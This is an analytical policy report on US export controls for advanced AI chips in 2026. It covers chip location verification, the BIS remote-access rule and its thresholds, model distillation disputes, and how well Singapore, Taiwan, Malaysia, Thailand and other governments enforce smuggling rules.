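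The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Commerce would have to require location verification before export, "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. That wording doesn't require timing checks. Facility inspections or company attestations would also be acceptable, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Such an attestation is a company's formal statement, not a chip's signature, and a buyer willing to sign a false end-user certificate would presumably sign a false attestation too.

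By November 2026 the Senate's defence bill included the Act. The Trump administration had discussed the chip bills with lawmakers without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the measure negotiators accepted for the final defence package in early December is set to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If Congress passes it in that form, its effect will depend largely on whether Commerce accepts a customer's own inventory software or insists on a test that would be hard for a hostile customer to pass.

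Supporters mainly argue that location checks would help BIS with its shortage of staff, since its few officers abroad could go straight to sites whose chips had failed to respond to a check. The CAIS Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, adds in its paper *The Chip Security Act* that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and generous licensing, which lets more chips leak. The fund believes location checks resolve this dilemma, but they would only ease it. BIS could license a Malaysian data centre with more confidence, but would still have to judge whether the data centre was a front and who was using the chips.

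### Objections from industry, buyers and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this. Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in the story, but within three weeks Nvidia was requiring neoclouds to use a location tool, which makes his account easier to believe. The objection that the requirements are untested is stronger, because monitoring 100,000 chips for customers who volunteered is weak evidence that tracking would work on customers who want to cheat.

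The security objection is that a tracking feature could also give attackers a way into the chip. Nvidia argued in August 2025 that its chips should not have kill switches or backdoors because hackers would find them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the bill to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, which only one commercial phone ever used.

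The comparison with the Clipper chip is weak in one respect, because that chip was designed to let officials read messages, whereas a location check needs only a signature and a clock. But any new firmware can have flaws, and this firmware would handle secret keys and respond to outside requests, so independent experts should examine it before it becomes compulsory.

The CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but under the clause it quotes, the bill merely may not be read as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or a geofence (which stops a chip outside a permitted area). A manufacturer could still add one. Neither Fleet Intelligence nor the Act would give anyone a way to disable a smuggled chip.

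Buyers worry about delay and about being treated as suspects. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with a base in Malaysia. He said the new American rules risked "vilifying an entire region" and added another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening. But he also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped with approval. For an honest buyer, running a small program on each server is a much lighter burden than being refused a licence.

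Privacy is a stronger reason for caution about Fleet Intelligence than about timing checks in general, because the tool reports how heavily a customer uses its chips, which a competitor or a foreign government might want to know. A landmark server needs to record only which chip answered and how fast. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests going further by having the chip measure its own distance from a server without identifying itself. The chip could then prove that it was in a permitted area without revealing where.

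China objects to remote location checks. Its officials have warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors", according to Vietnam Star. The objection gives Washington little reason to drop a check that would expose chips China was not supposed to receive. It has more force for licensed H200s, because a Chinese buyer would be letting an American company or agency monitor its equipment. Governments in Southeast Asia may share some of China's suspicion. Running the landmark servers jointly with the host country and publishing the code would partly address it.

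Infobae reports that Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. *5G CATS* includes a similar short-lived permission that expires when a chip fails a location check and returns when it next passes. This is less severe than destroying the chip's key, but a customer training a large model would still lose working time whenever a reply from a correctly located chip arrived too late.

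## Monitoring rented computing power and access to models

A location check can confirm that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur while a company in Shanghai is using it. A customer can train a model on rented chips by sending its data and programs over the internet and downloading the finished model. Tan (2026) notes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that some uses, such as autonomous weapons, need a chip on site. Rented chips are enough for training the most advanced models and for analysing intelligence.

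The known deals are large. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. Megaspeed also rents to Chinese companies. In May 2026 Tan called such arrangements "perfectly legal". Six months later BIS said some of them had needed a licence since 2023.

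### The dispute over "for an entity"

BIS had advised since 2009 that providing computing capacity was not an export. The 2023 rule requires a licence for chips sent "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, and BIS now interprets "for" as "on behalf of". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS says the rule "is not, and has never been limited" to chips that a Chinese company receives itself. On this reading, the rule also covers chips that such a company bought or mainly uses remotely.

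The old advice and the new claim can sometimes both be right, because the advice concerned a service and the 2023 rule concerns shipments of hardware. If a Chinese company pays for 1,000 H100s and has them installed in Malaysia, it is natural to say the seller shipped them for that company.

BIS's argument is weaker if a Malaysian operator bought the chips for its own business and rented most of them to a Chinese customer. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting. The phrase "for an entity" also gives no percentage, so an operator could hardly have known that BIS would set the threshold at half of the computing power. An investigator would also need to know what the seller expected at the time of shipment, before any customer had logged in.

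### What section 744.24 requires

Under the November 2026 rule's limit, set out in section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to ship chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to "covered" companies. A covered company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

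The limit without a licence is a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can give covered companies access to up to 757 of them. The number is lower for newer chips with a higher TPP.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 |
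| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 28 |

Tencent's 15,000 B200s would be 45 times the limit. Total processing performance (TPP) measures speed, so renting 800 H100s for a weekend appears to count the same as renting them for a year.

The limit applies to the total computing power rented to all covered customers, whatever their share of the operator's business. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 2,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 980 of them to Chinese companies, which would put it well over the limit.

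Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips among "linked" sites. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* quotes the definition, which covers data centres whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole".

The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Holland & Knight, if a Singapore company rents the chips and trains a model for a firm in Beijing, this counts as computing power supplied "for" the Beijing firm, as does supplying it with models.

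A data centre can need a licence long after its chips arrive, because BIS treats it as a new transfer if the centre starts serving covered companies above the limit. WilmerHale say the requirement applies to whoever holds the hardware, including an operator that had no part in importing it, and there is no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Suppliers shipping without a licence must warn recipients about this requirement.

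Data centres that were already over the limit and still have no licence when the 90 days end on 17 February 2027 "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift. An operator that ignores the deadline therefore risks losing future chip supplies, but it is less clear what violation BIS could charge it with.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social media companies use to rank products or posts. The data centre must supply computing power to the covered company only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. The exemption does not cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026).

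A chip supplier that wants to show it did not know of a forbidden use must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and must be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in the embargoed countries or Macau. These checks are wider than the test for a covered company, which depends on where the headquarters are. A Singapore company with a large Chinese shareholder might not be covered, but the data centre would still have to record the shareholder.

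### Who holds the evidence

The data centre's operator holds most of the information needed for monitoring. BIS can ask suppliers for their files on the operator, but those files describe the operator's checks and may contain little about what each customer does.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | What limits access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer ownership | Operator; company registers | Whether the customer has a Chinese parent | Nominee owners; closed registers |
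| Contracts | Operator and customer | How many chips the customer reserved, and whether it may resell them | Confidentiality clauses |
| Payments | Operator; banks | Who really pays | Bank secrecy; the payer may be an agent |
| Energy use | Operator; electricity supplier | Whether the site's chips are running | Commercial secrecy; a site total doesn't separate customers |
| Capacity supplied | Operator's billing system | The TPP available to each customer | Commercial secrecy |
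| Broad usage patterns | Operator | Whether the customer is probably training a model or serving users | Customers' privacy |

Energy records can help officials check a whole site but not find a customer inside it. The 95 H100 servers that exceed the limit need about 1.3 megawatts with cooling, an eighth of the 10 megawatts at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. In a 50-megawatt data centre, their power use would be too small a share of the total to stand out. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could compare the two figures to detect missing chips, but they would still need customer records to find out who was renting the rest.

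Usage patterns can help show whether rented chips are being used to train a large model. Training keeps a block of chips busy for weeks, with heavy traffic between them, whereas the load from chatbot users rises and falls through the day. Tan reports that cloud providers generally say they don't monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability to do so.

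An auditor could learn a lot without looking at customers' data. Suppose a site has 2,000 H100s, which can supply 1.44 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. The invoices account for 1 million, and the operator says the chips were otherwise idle, but the power records indicate that every server was busy. The missing 440,000 hours equal about 611 chips running all month. The operator may have used them itself or lent them to a partner, and it should have records of either. The auditor could then choose customers at random and trace each one's owners and payments.

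The exemption for recommender systems is much harder to audit. Companies train recommender systems, like chatbots, on large blocks of chips, so broad usage patterns may not distinguish the two. The auditor would have to inspect the customer's software, the kind of access customers and providers resist most.

### Four tenants with one hidden owner

A Shanghai company could own four small companies that each rent 200 H100s in the same Japanese data centre. The four companies' paperwork might list headquarters in Singapore, Dubai, London and Kuala Lumpur. Japan is not one of the five countries for which the November rule introduced a separate licence requirement.

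Each tenant has access to about 3.2 million TPP, roughly a quarter of the limit, but together they have 12.7 million. The split order is still unlawful, because the limit applies to the combined computing power of all covered customers at a site. The scheme works only if the operator doesn't discover that the tenants are covered customers.

Company registers probably won't show that the four customers are linked if nominees hold the shares. The operator could notice that one bank account pays all four bills, that the contracts use the same contact address, or that the four blocks of chips start and stop together and exchange data. Login addresses are weaker evidence, since Tan notes that customers can hide them with virtual private networks.

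These signs also have innocent explanations. The four firms might share an investor, a payment agent or a reseller that set up their accounts. The operator should ask who ultimately pays and benefits, and confirm the answer with someone the tenants don't control, such as their bank. If the operator can't explain the tenants' ownership to its chip supplier, the supplier has to presume a violation. If the tenants produce convincing false papers, the operator and the supplier may both lack the "knowledge" that triggers the requirement.

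Tan suggests compliance audits when a renter exceeds a certain amount of computing power. Each of the four tenants would stay below that threshold unless the operator first grouped customers by owner and payer.

The scheme is harder to detect if the tenants use four unconnected data centres in different countries. Each site then supplies only 200 chips, and no operator can see the others' contracts. If the Shanghai company connected the four blocks to train one model, BIS might argue that the sites had become linked. But the definition describes networks that join data centres into a whole, and in this case a customer would have connected them without telling the operators. To notice the pattern, BIS would need bank records, intelligence or the suppliers' files from all four sites.

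### How much Chinese companies rent

Nobody has a reliable total for the US computing power that China rents through the cloud. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

The upper end of this range is an estimate of the computing power that anyone, anywhere, could rent, while the lower end comes from press reports of Chinese rentals. For the upper figure, King starts with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold between 2022 and 2025. She subtracts chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out, and then the capacity that leading American AI developers use. Further adjustments leave about 9 million. King thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure, and she cites a simulation by the newsletter ChinaTalk that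 produced about 1 million.

The estimates of 670,000 and 1 million roughly agree, but this is only mild support because both may depend on some of the same reported deals. Reports can miss private contracts and include capacity that isn't running yet. King knows of no provider that gives the public or the US government a figure for its Chinese customers. Until providers do, the evidence supports little more precision than "probably several hundred thousand, possibly more."

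Even at the low figure, the November rule appears to matter. To rent 670,000 H100s without a licence, Chinese companies would have to spread them over about 885 unlinked data centres, each just below the limit. Hidden owners could preserve some access, but they would struggle to replace all of it.

### Losing customers to other suppliers

Tan's main commercial objection is that checking every customer's ownership costs money and drives some customers away. Foreign operators may then buy Chinese chips instead, especially in Southeast Asia. Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's capacity for five to seven years, so some operators must now choose between a long contract and their future supply of Nvidia chips.

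The immediate risk seems limited because, as Tan acknowledges, Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. Operators with mostly non-Chinese customers have little reason to give up Nvidia. Those that depend on Chinese customers have a stronger reason, but they are also the kind whose purchases the rule aims to restrict. The objection will become more serious if Chinese factories produce more chips, because these operators would then be ready to buy them.

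American agencies would also lose a source of intelligence if Chinese developers moved from US cloud providers to Chinese ones. The agencies can collect information about foreigners abroad from US providers, so a Chinese developer that rents from one may reveal something about its work. Tan leaves open how valuable the information is. Concern about this collection may explain why Chinese companies seem to prefer data centres outside the United States, even though the new rule doesn't cover data centres inside the country.

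China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised "necessary measures", according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. China restricted rare earth exports in 2025, partly in response to the Affiliates Rule, so the warning has some credibility.

### Access to models

A Chinese company can also benefit from American computing power by using a model that an American company has already trained. If it obtains the model's weights, it can run and modify the model without the developer's involvement. A company with only an account can send questions and receive answers, but the weights stay on the developer's servers.

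The US Diffusion Rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but the government abandoned it before exporters had to comply. The November 2026 rule deleted the control, along with a provision that extended it to some weights produced abroad (National Law Review, 2026).

The deletion of the control on model weights matters most for a developer that wants to install its model in a foreign data centre, because it no longer needs a licence specifically for the weights. Developers already guard their closed weights for commercial reasons. A thief would not have applied for a licence, though prosecutors could have used the control to bring an additional charge.

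The dispute in 2026 was mainly about distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to imitate them. Developers routinely distill their own models, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use the technique to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese company DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of distillation on an "industrial" scale, which China denied. DeepSeek had said in 2025 that it did not train its R1 model on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that web pages used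 to train an earlier model might have contained text written by OpenAI's models.

By Anthropic's figures, each account averaged fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A provider therefore has to find connections between accounts, such as shared payment details, similar sign-up times, common network addresses, or thousands of questions that follow one template. Much the same clues would expose the four tenants, and they can mislead in the same way, because a legitimate reseller may also run many similar accounts.

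The accusers hold the logs and compete with the companies they accuse, so outsiders can't easily check the allegations. Even proof that a company collected the answers wouldn't show how much they improved its model. Finding an American model's phrases in a Chinese model's output is even weaker evidence, because such phrases are now common on the web.

Export controls probably don't cover ordinary use of a model over the internet. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export, provided they can't download it and don't receive code or controlled technology. A chatbot that answers general questions fits that description. The November rule did not add a control on training other models on a model's answers.

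Section 744.24 could still apply if the model runs abroad, because it counts computing power used to supply models to covered companies. An American developer serving Chinese firms from a data centre in Singapore could therefore take that site over the limit. The same service run from Virginia would fall outside the rule, though the customer might not notice the difference.

American developers rely mainly on closing accounts and enforcing their contracts. BIS could put a company on the Entity List if it judged that the company's conduct harmed national security. This would make it harder for the company to buy American chips and software, but the company could still ask someone else to open an account for it.

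## Judging whether other governments enforce the rules

American agents cannot search a warehouse in Johor or force a data centre in Bangkok to open its customer files. Local police and customs officers can, if their law allows it and their government wants them to. When chips are smuggled through a country, US officials therefore have to find out why nobody there stopped them. Training will help a customs service that can't recognise an AI server, but it won't help if the government doesn't want to enforce the rules.

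BIS now routinely has to judge how well other governments enforce export controls. When it reviews a licence application for one of the five countries singled out in November 2026, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). These criteria are broad, so to apply them officials have to break them into questions they can answer with evidence.

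### Assessing a country

| Question | Evidence to look for | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does the country's own law cover re-export and transit? | Statute, control list, permit rules | A law on exports may not reach goods that only change planes |
| Can officers search, seize and demand records? | Legal powers and past seizures | Some powers apply only if a victim complains |
| Does it have trained staff? | Specialist licensing officers and investigators | Total customs staff, most of whom check other goods |
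| Does it admit inspectors? | Visits completed, delays, refusals | A visit that the buyer had weeks to prepare for |
| Does it share data? | Replies to actual requests, and how long they took | Signed agreements that nobody uses |
| Does it bring cases? | Charges, verdicts, sentences | A lack of cases may mean a lack of looking |
| What does it gain from the trade? | Investment, port business, reliance on the US or China | Interests often pull both ways |

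Counts of detected smuggling cases can be misleading, because better enforcement uncovers more of them. Suppose two countries each import 10,000 servers and smugglers divert 500 from each. If investigators detect 20% of the diverted servers in one country and 2% in the other, they find 100 and 10 respectively. The more diligent country then appears to have ten times as much smuggling. A fairer comparison is to give each government the same number of tip-offs and count how many it follows up.

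A government with a weak enforcement record may be unable to enforce the rules, unwilling to, or in lawful disagreement with them. A small, specific request helps to show which. For example, BIS could give a trade ministry the serial numbers of 200 servers and ask whether they are still in the country. Officials who lack staff or legal powers will probably say so and accept help. If officials have the powers but ignore the request and turn down help, unwillingness is the better explanation. Officials who disagree with the American rule will answer that sending the servers abroad broke no local law, and should give any other government the same answer.

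A government can legitimately decline to enforce American re-export rules. No treaty obliges other countries to enforce them, and many governments object to foreign laws that claim to apply on their territory. An assessor should record the gap in coverage without treating it as bad faith.

The assessor also needs to know whom to ask, since the licensing office, the border service and the investigators usually belong to different ministries.

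| Country | Licensing | Border and investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore Customs | Singapore Customs; police |
| Malaysia | Investment, Trade and Industry Ministry | Customs Department; police |
| Thailand | Department of Foreign Trade | Customs Department; Department of Special Investigation |
| Taiwan | International Trade Administration | Customs; Investigation Bureau; Coast Guard; police |
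| United Arab Emirates | Executive Office for Control and Non-Proliferation | Federal and emirate customs services; police |
| Netherlands | Foreign ministry, through a customs office | Customs; fiscal investigators; two intelligence services |
| Japan | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry | Customs; police public-security bureaus |
| South Korea | Trade ministry | Customs; police; National Intelligence Service |

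### Singapore and Taiwan: lying to the seller

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act covers exports, transit, transhipment and brokering. But the government does not enforce other countries' export controls, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated on 17 November 2026. He also promised firm action against businesses that use Singapore to get round those controls, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

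The prosecution of Aperia, a Singapore group that sold servers and cloud services, shows how the two positions are compatible. Prosecutors accuse its managers of lying to suppliers, which is a crime in Singapore wherever the servers went. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* reports that between November 2023 and February 2025 the managers allegedly told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The servers went to Malaysia. In March 2025 Singapore's home affairs minister said it was unclear whether they had stayed there, according to Reuters' *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*.

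Singapore's police started the inquiry after an anonymous tip, which the minister said had not come from any foreign state. Acting before another government supplied a case counts in Singapore's favour. Police arrested nine people in February 2025, and prosecutors charged three of them. Progress since then has been slow. Malay Mail's *Nvidia chip scandal* (2025) reports that four months later, police had examined 35 of 53 electronic devices and were still waiting for some foreign agencies to reply, a delay Singapore could not control.

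In July 2026 Singapore prosecutors charged four companies, and police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million. In November prosecutors charged a fifth person, Sean Ler Shi Bingzhe, and two companies he had helped to run. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that these two companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia for more than $100 million. They were due back in court on 4 January 2027.

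That price works out at about $109,000 a server, compared with $281,000 for the H100 servers in the Earthmade order. Many of the 917 servers probably held fewer chips or weaker ones, which is consistent with the authorities saying only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips.

A fraud charge requires deception, so it would not fit a dealer who bought second-hand servers without making any promises and shipped them to Shenzhen with accurate papers. Singapore could prosecute that dealer only if its own export law restricted the shipment. The government imposed its own controls on electronics exports to Russia in March 2022 but has not done the same for AI chips bound for China, so the gap reflects a policy choice as well as a legal principle.

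Critics of Singapore have often cited Nvidia's sales figures, which once attributed 22% of the company's revenue to Singapore. That figure mostly reflected where customers received their bills, and only 1% of Nvidia's chips were in use in Singapore. Wong said most of the chips billed there never crossed the border, which leaves Singapore Customs with no cargo to inspect. Nvidia now reports sales by the location of the customer's headquarters, and the United States, Taiwan and China account for 98% of them.

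Singapore also let American officers check Megaspeed's servers in June 2025, and Wong has offered to facilitate more checks. He said the country could cope with losing some transhipment business and cared more about getting chips for its own data centres. That gives the government a strong reason to keep American trust. On this evidence, Singapore can enforce its law and is largely willing to, and the remaining dispute is about what that law should cover.

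Taiwanese prosecutors have also built a case on the claim that sellers were deceived. The Keelung indictment concerns Feihu Technology, a server trader that was on Nvidia's list of approved customers. UDN's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* gives the fullest account. In September 2025 Feihu's general manager allegedly signed a statement that the company was the end user and would install the servers in Taiwan. Two days later, staff from Nvidia and Super Micro inspected the data centre Feihu claimed to be renting. Feihu allegedly presented a price quotation as a lease and hid the fact that the space could not support 130 servers.

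Feihu received its 130 servers in three batches. It sent 16 straight from Taiwan to China and 50 through Indonesia. Another eight went to a Japanese company that the traders allegedly helped to control, then to Hong Kong and the mainland. When an exporter tried to send the last 56 to Japan, Taiwanese customs officers noticed something wrong and demanded a permit for strategic high-tech goods. He allegedly applied for one with pages pasted together from Super Micro's website, and the servers never left Taiwan.

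Customs stopped 43% of the servers, but only after several shipments had got through. The 16 that went directly to China are the most worrying, because a large consignment on that route should have attracted attention even without an intelligence tip.

Several agencies moved quickly once the case was open. UDN's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴* reports that the Investigation Bureau, the Coast Guard and Keelung's police carried out three waves of searches. Prosecutors indicted eight people in August 2026, including an Nvidia manager and two Super Micro employees. The ninth defendant, Feihu's owner, is a fugitive. Super Micro said its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees, according to AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026).

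The charges are breach of trust and forgery. Prosecutors argue that the defendants damaged Nvidia and Super Micro by undermining their sales controls, hurting their reputations and exposing later exports to compulsory inspection. They are seeking the five-year maximum sentence for four of the defendants. Lianhe Zaobao's *串谋走私AI服务器至大陆 台起诉英伟达美超微员工等九人* reports that the traders made $21.2 million after the cost of the goods, or about $287,000 for each of the 74 servers that reached China. With profits that large, a five-year maximum may not deter other traders. The case shows that Taiwan is willing to investigate, but its screening of outbound cargo looks weaker.

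### Malaysia and Thailand: missing information

Malaysia has had a Strategic Trade Act since 2010, and in July 2025 it announced that anyone exporting, transhipping or moving American high-performance AI chips through the country would need a permit. Asia Financial's *China May be Hit by Malaysia's Move to Slow Data Centre Growth* notes that the rule left Chinese data centres free to import the chips for use inside Malaysia. The trade ministry therefore learns of a chip only when someone applies to send it out of the country, and smugglers won't apply.

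Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." Bloomberg's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that he has asked the US government for the names. Importers file customs declarations, so Malaysia should already have some of this information. But the tariff codes are broad, and officials may have had no reason to separate AI servers from other computers.

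His earlier statements are harder to reconcile. On 12 November he said that some tenants of Malaysian data centres had imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The following week, in Shenzhen, he said he had seen no documents showing that tenants had done this, and that "we cannot simply accuse", according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. He may have been repeating an allegation the first time. But if American prosecutors are right about the Earthmade case, a Malaysian official received an email saying that 27 servers had gone to China. Malaysian investigators could find out who that official was and whether he or she told anyone. That would be better evidence of whether Malaysia was unable or unwilling to enforce the rules than another ministerial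 statement.

Malaysia's government now plans to require data centres to disclose their chip imports, electricity use, operators and locations. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that disclosure will cover only processors under US export controls, and that the Digital Ministry expects to introduce a separate data-centre bill in 2027. The trade ministry doesn't yet have details of the operators' Chinese customers. Many operators have promised their customers confidentiality, and those that rent out only space and power may not know who uses the chips.

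Power records will be a crude check on the declared number of chips. Newer servers draw more power, so a full load of 10 megawatts could mean 980 eight-chip H100 servers or 700 eight-chip B200 servers. Lightly used servers draw less, which widens the range. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that Johari did not say whether operators must give models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. With serial numbers, a Malaysian officer could run the sampling test that would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case.

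Malaysia has a lot to lose from strict enforcement. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of its approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). But the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about 60 billion ringgit against 38 billion from China, and the data centres need American chips. After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in November, the ministry had data centres told not to host or serve them. Less than two weeks earlier, Johari had said he could not see which law would let him investigate Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

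Most of this record reflects an inability to enforce the rules, but that inability comes partly from the government's decision not to require import permits. If the new law requires serial numbers and inspections, that would be good evidence that the government is willing to enforce them. If it requires only totals, the ministry would know little more than it does now.

Thailand's enforcement is harder to judge because there is less evidence. Its 2019 law on goods related to weapons of mass destruction gives the Department of Foreign Trade powers over dual-use exports. A deputy commerce minister, Kirida Bhaopichitr, said in November 2026 that Thailand would scrutinise data centres that import advanced chips and act against any that re-export them, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. Thuntee Sukchotrat, a Thai technology executive,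 said in UDN's *美嚴管先進AI晶片出口* that the country's ability to supervise chip controls was untested, especially when someone with a legitimate account uses computing power for a hidden beneficiary.

The Thai distributor SIS turned down orders and rental requests for AI servers worth between one billion and ten billion baht (roughly $30 million to $300 million) after tracing the real user or parent company to China, according to HeadTopics' *สหรัฐฯ ปิดกั้นการเข้าถึงชิป AI ในไทยและอาเซียน* (2026). Thai investigators could ask SIS who those buyers were and check whether they found another supplier.

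The same article cites an estimate by the bank OCBC that China-linked projects make up about 38.4% of Thailand's approved data-centre capacity. That gives the government a reason to move cautiously, but owning or renting a data centre is not evidence of smuggling. The clearest test of Thai enforcement will be what the authorities do about the $2.5 billion of servers that OBON reportedly bought.

### The Gulf states and the equipment makers

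In the Gulf, the US government relies more on approved buyers than on local customs officers. A Federal Register rule effective 10 July 2026 gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies licence-free access to advanced chips. Other buyers there need a licence, which BIS presumes it will approve, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The same presumption applies to Saudi Arabia and several of its neighbours.

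Relying on approved companies works if they are trustworthy and keep their chips. They have good reason to, since a leak could end their supply and jeopardise data-centre projects worth billions of dollars. But Dubai has long been a transit point for restricted goods, and after 2022 BIS put a number of Emirati traders on the Entity List for supplying Russia. An approved buyer's good record is therefore poor evidence of how the customs service would handle servers shipped by a small trader. There is even less public evidence on AI chip enforcement in Saudi Arabia, and BIS's favourable licensing policy does not prove that local authorities enforce the rules.

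An advanced lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on silicon, fills a large room and needs regular maintenance by the manufacturer's engineers, so ASML has a good idea where its machines are. Investigators have to worry more about spare parts, repair work and employees who leave with designs.

The Netherlands has applied its own licence requirement to ASML's more advanced machines since 2023. In 2024 it took over licensing for two models that the United States had been controlling, which gave Dutch officials a national law to enforce. China accounted for more than a third of ASML's sales that year, so the government has a large commercial interest in not tightening the controls further. Dutch courts have punished leaks, as in July 2025, when a Rotterdam court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years in prison for passing chip-making information to Russia.

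Japan has required licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment since July 2023, but an earlier case there shows why governments should not be graded by arrests. In 2020 Tokyo police arrested three executives of Ohkawara Kakohki, a maker of industrial spray dryers, for allegedly exporting dryers illegally to China and South Korea. The police were willing to act, but they misjudged whether the dryers needed a licence. One executive fell fatally ill in detention, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2021. Tokyo's High Court ruled in 2025 that the investigation had been unlawful.

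South Korea's cases have mostly been about stolen technology. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking memory-chip designs to a Chinese company. These cases show that investigators can trace engineers and files, but provide little evidence of how the customs service handles machines and parts. Samsung and SK Hynix also run factories in China that need imported equipment, which gives the government a reason to keep that trade open.

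When BIS extended its rules to foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which had comparable controls, but not South Korea. An exemption like this rewards a government for passing a law, but BIS has to follow cases to find out whether officials enforce it.

### Why five countries need licences

In November 2026 BIS began requiring licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. The public cases support this for the four Asian countries. Taiwanese servers passed through Indonesia and the Aperia servers through Singapore, and prosecutors allege that the Earthmade servers went through Malaysia. The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men* reports that the chips in the Tampa case allegedly went through Malaysia and Thailand.

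None of the prosecutions described here involved Brazil. BIS may have intelligence about Brazilian buyers, or it may expect smugglers to move there as smuggling through Southeast Asia gets harder. It has not published its evidence for including each country, so outsiders can't tell why it included Brazil.

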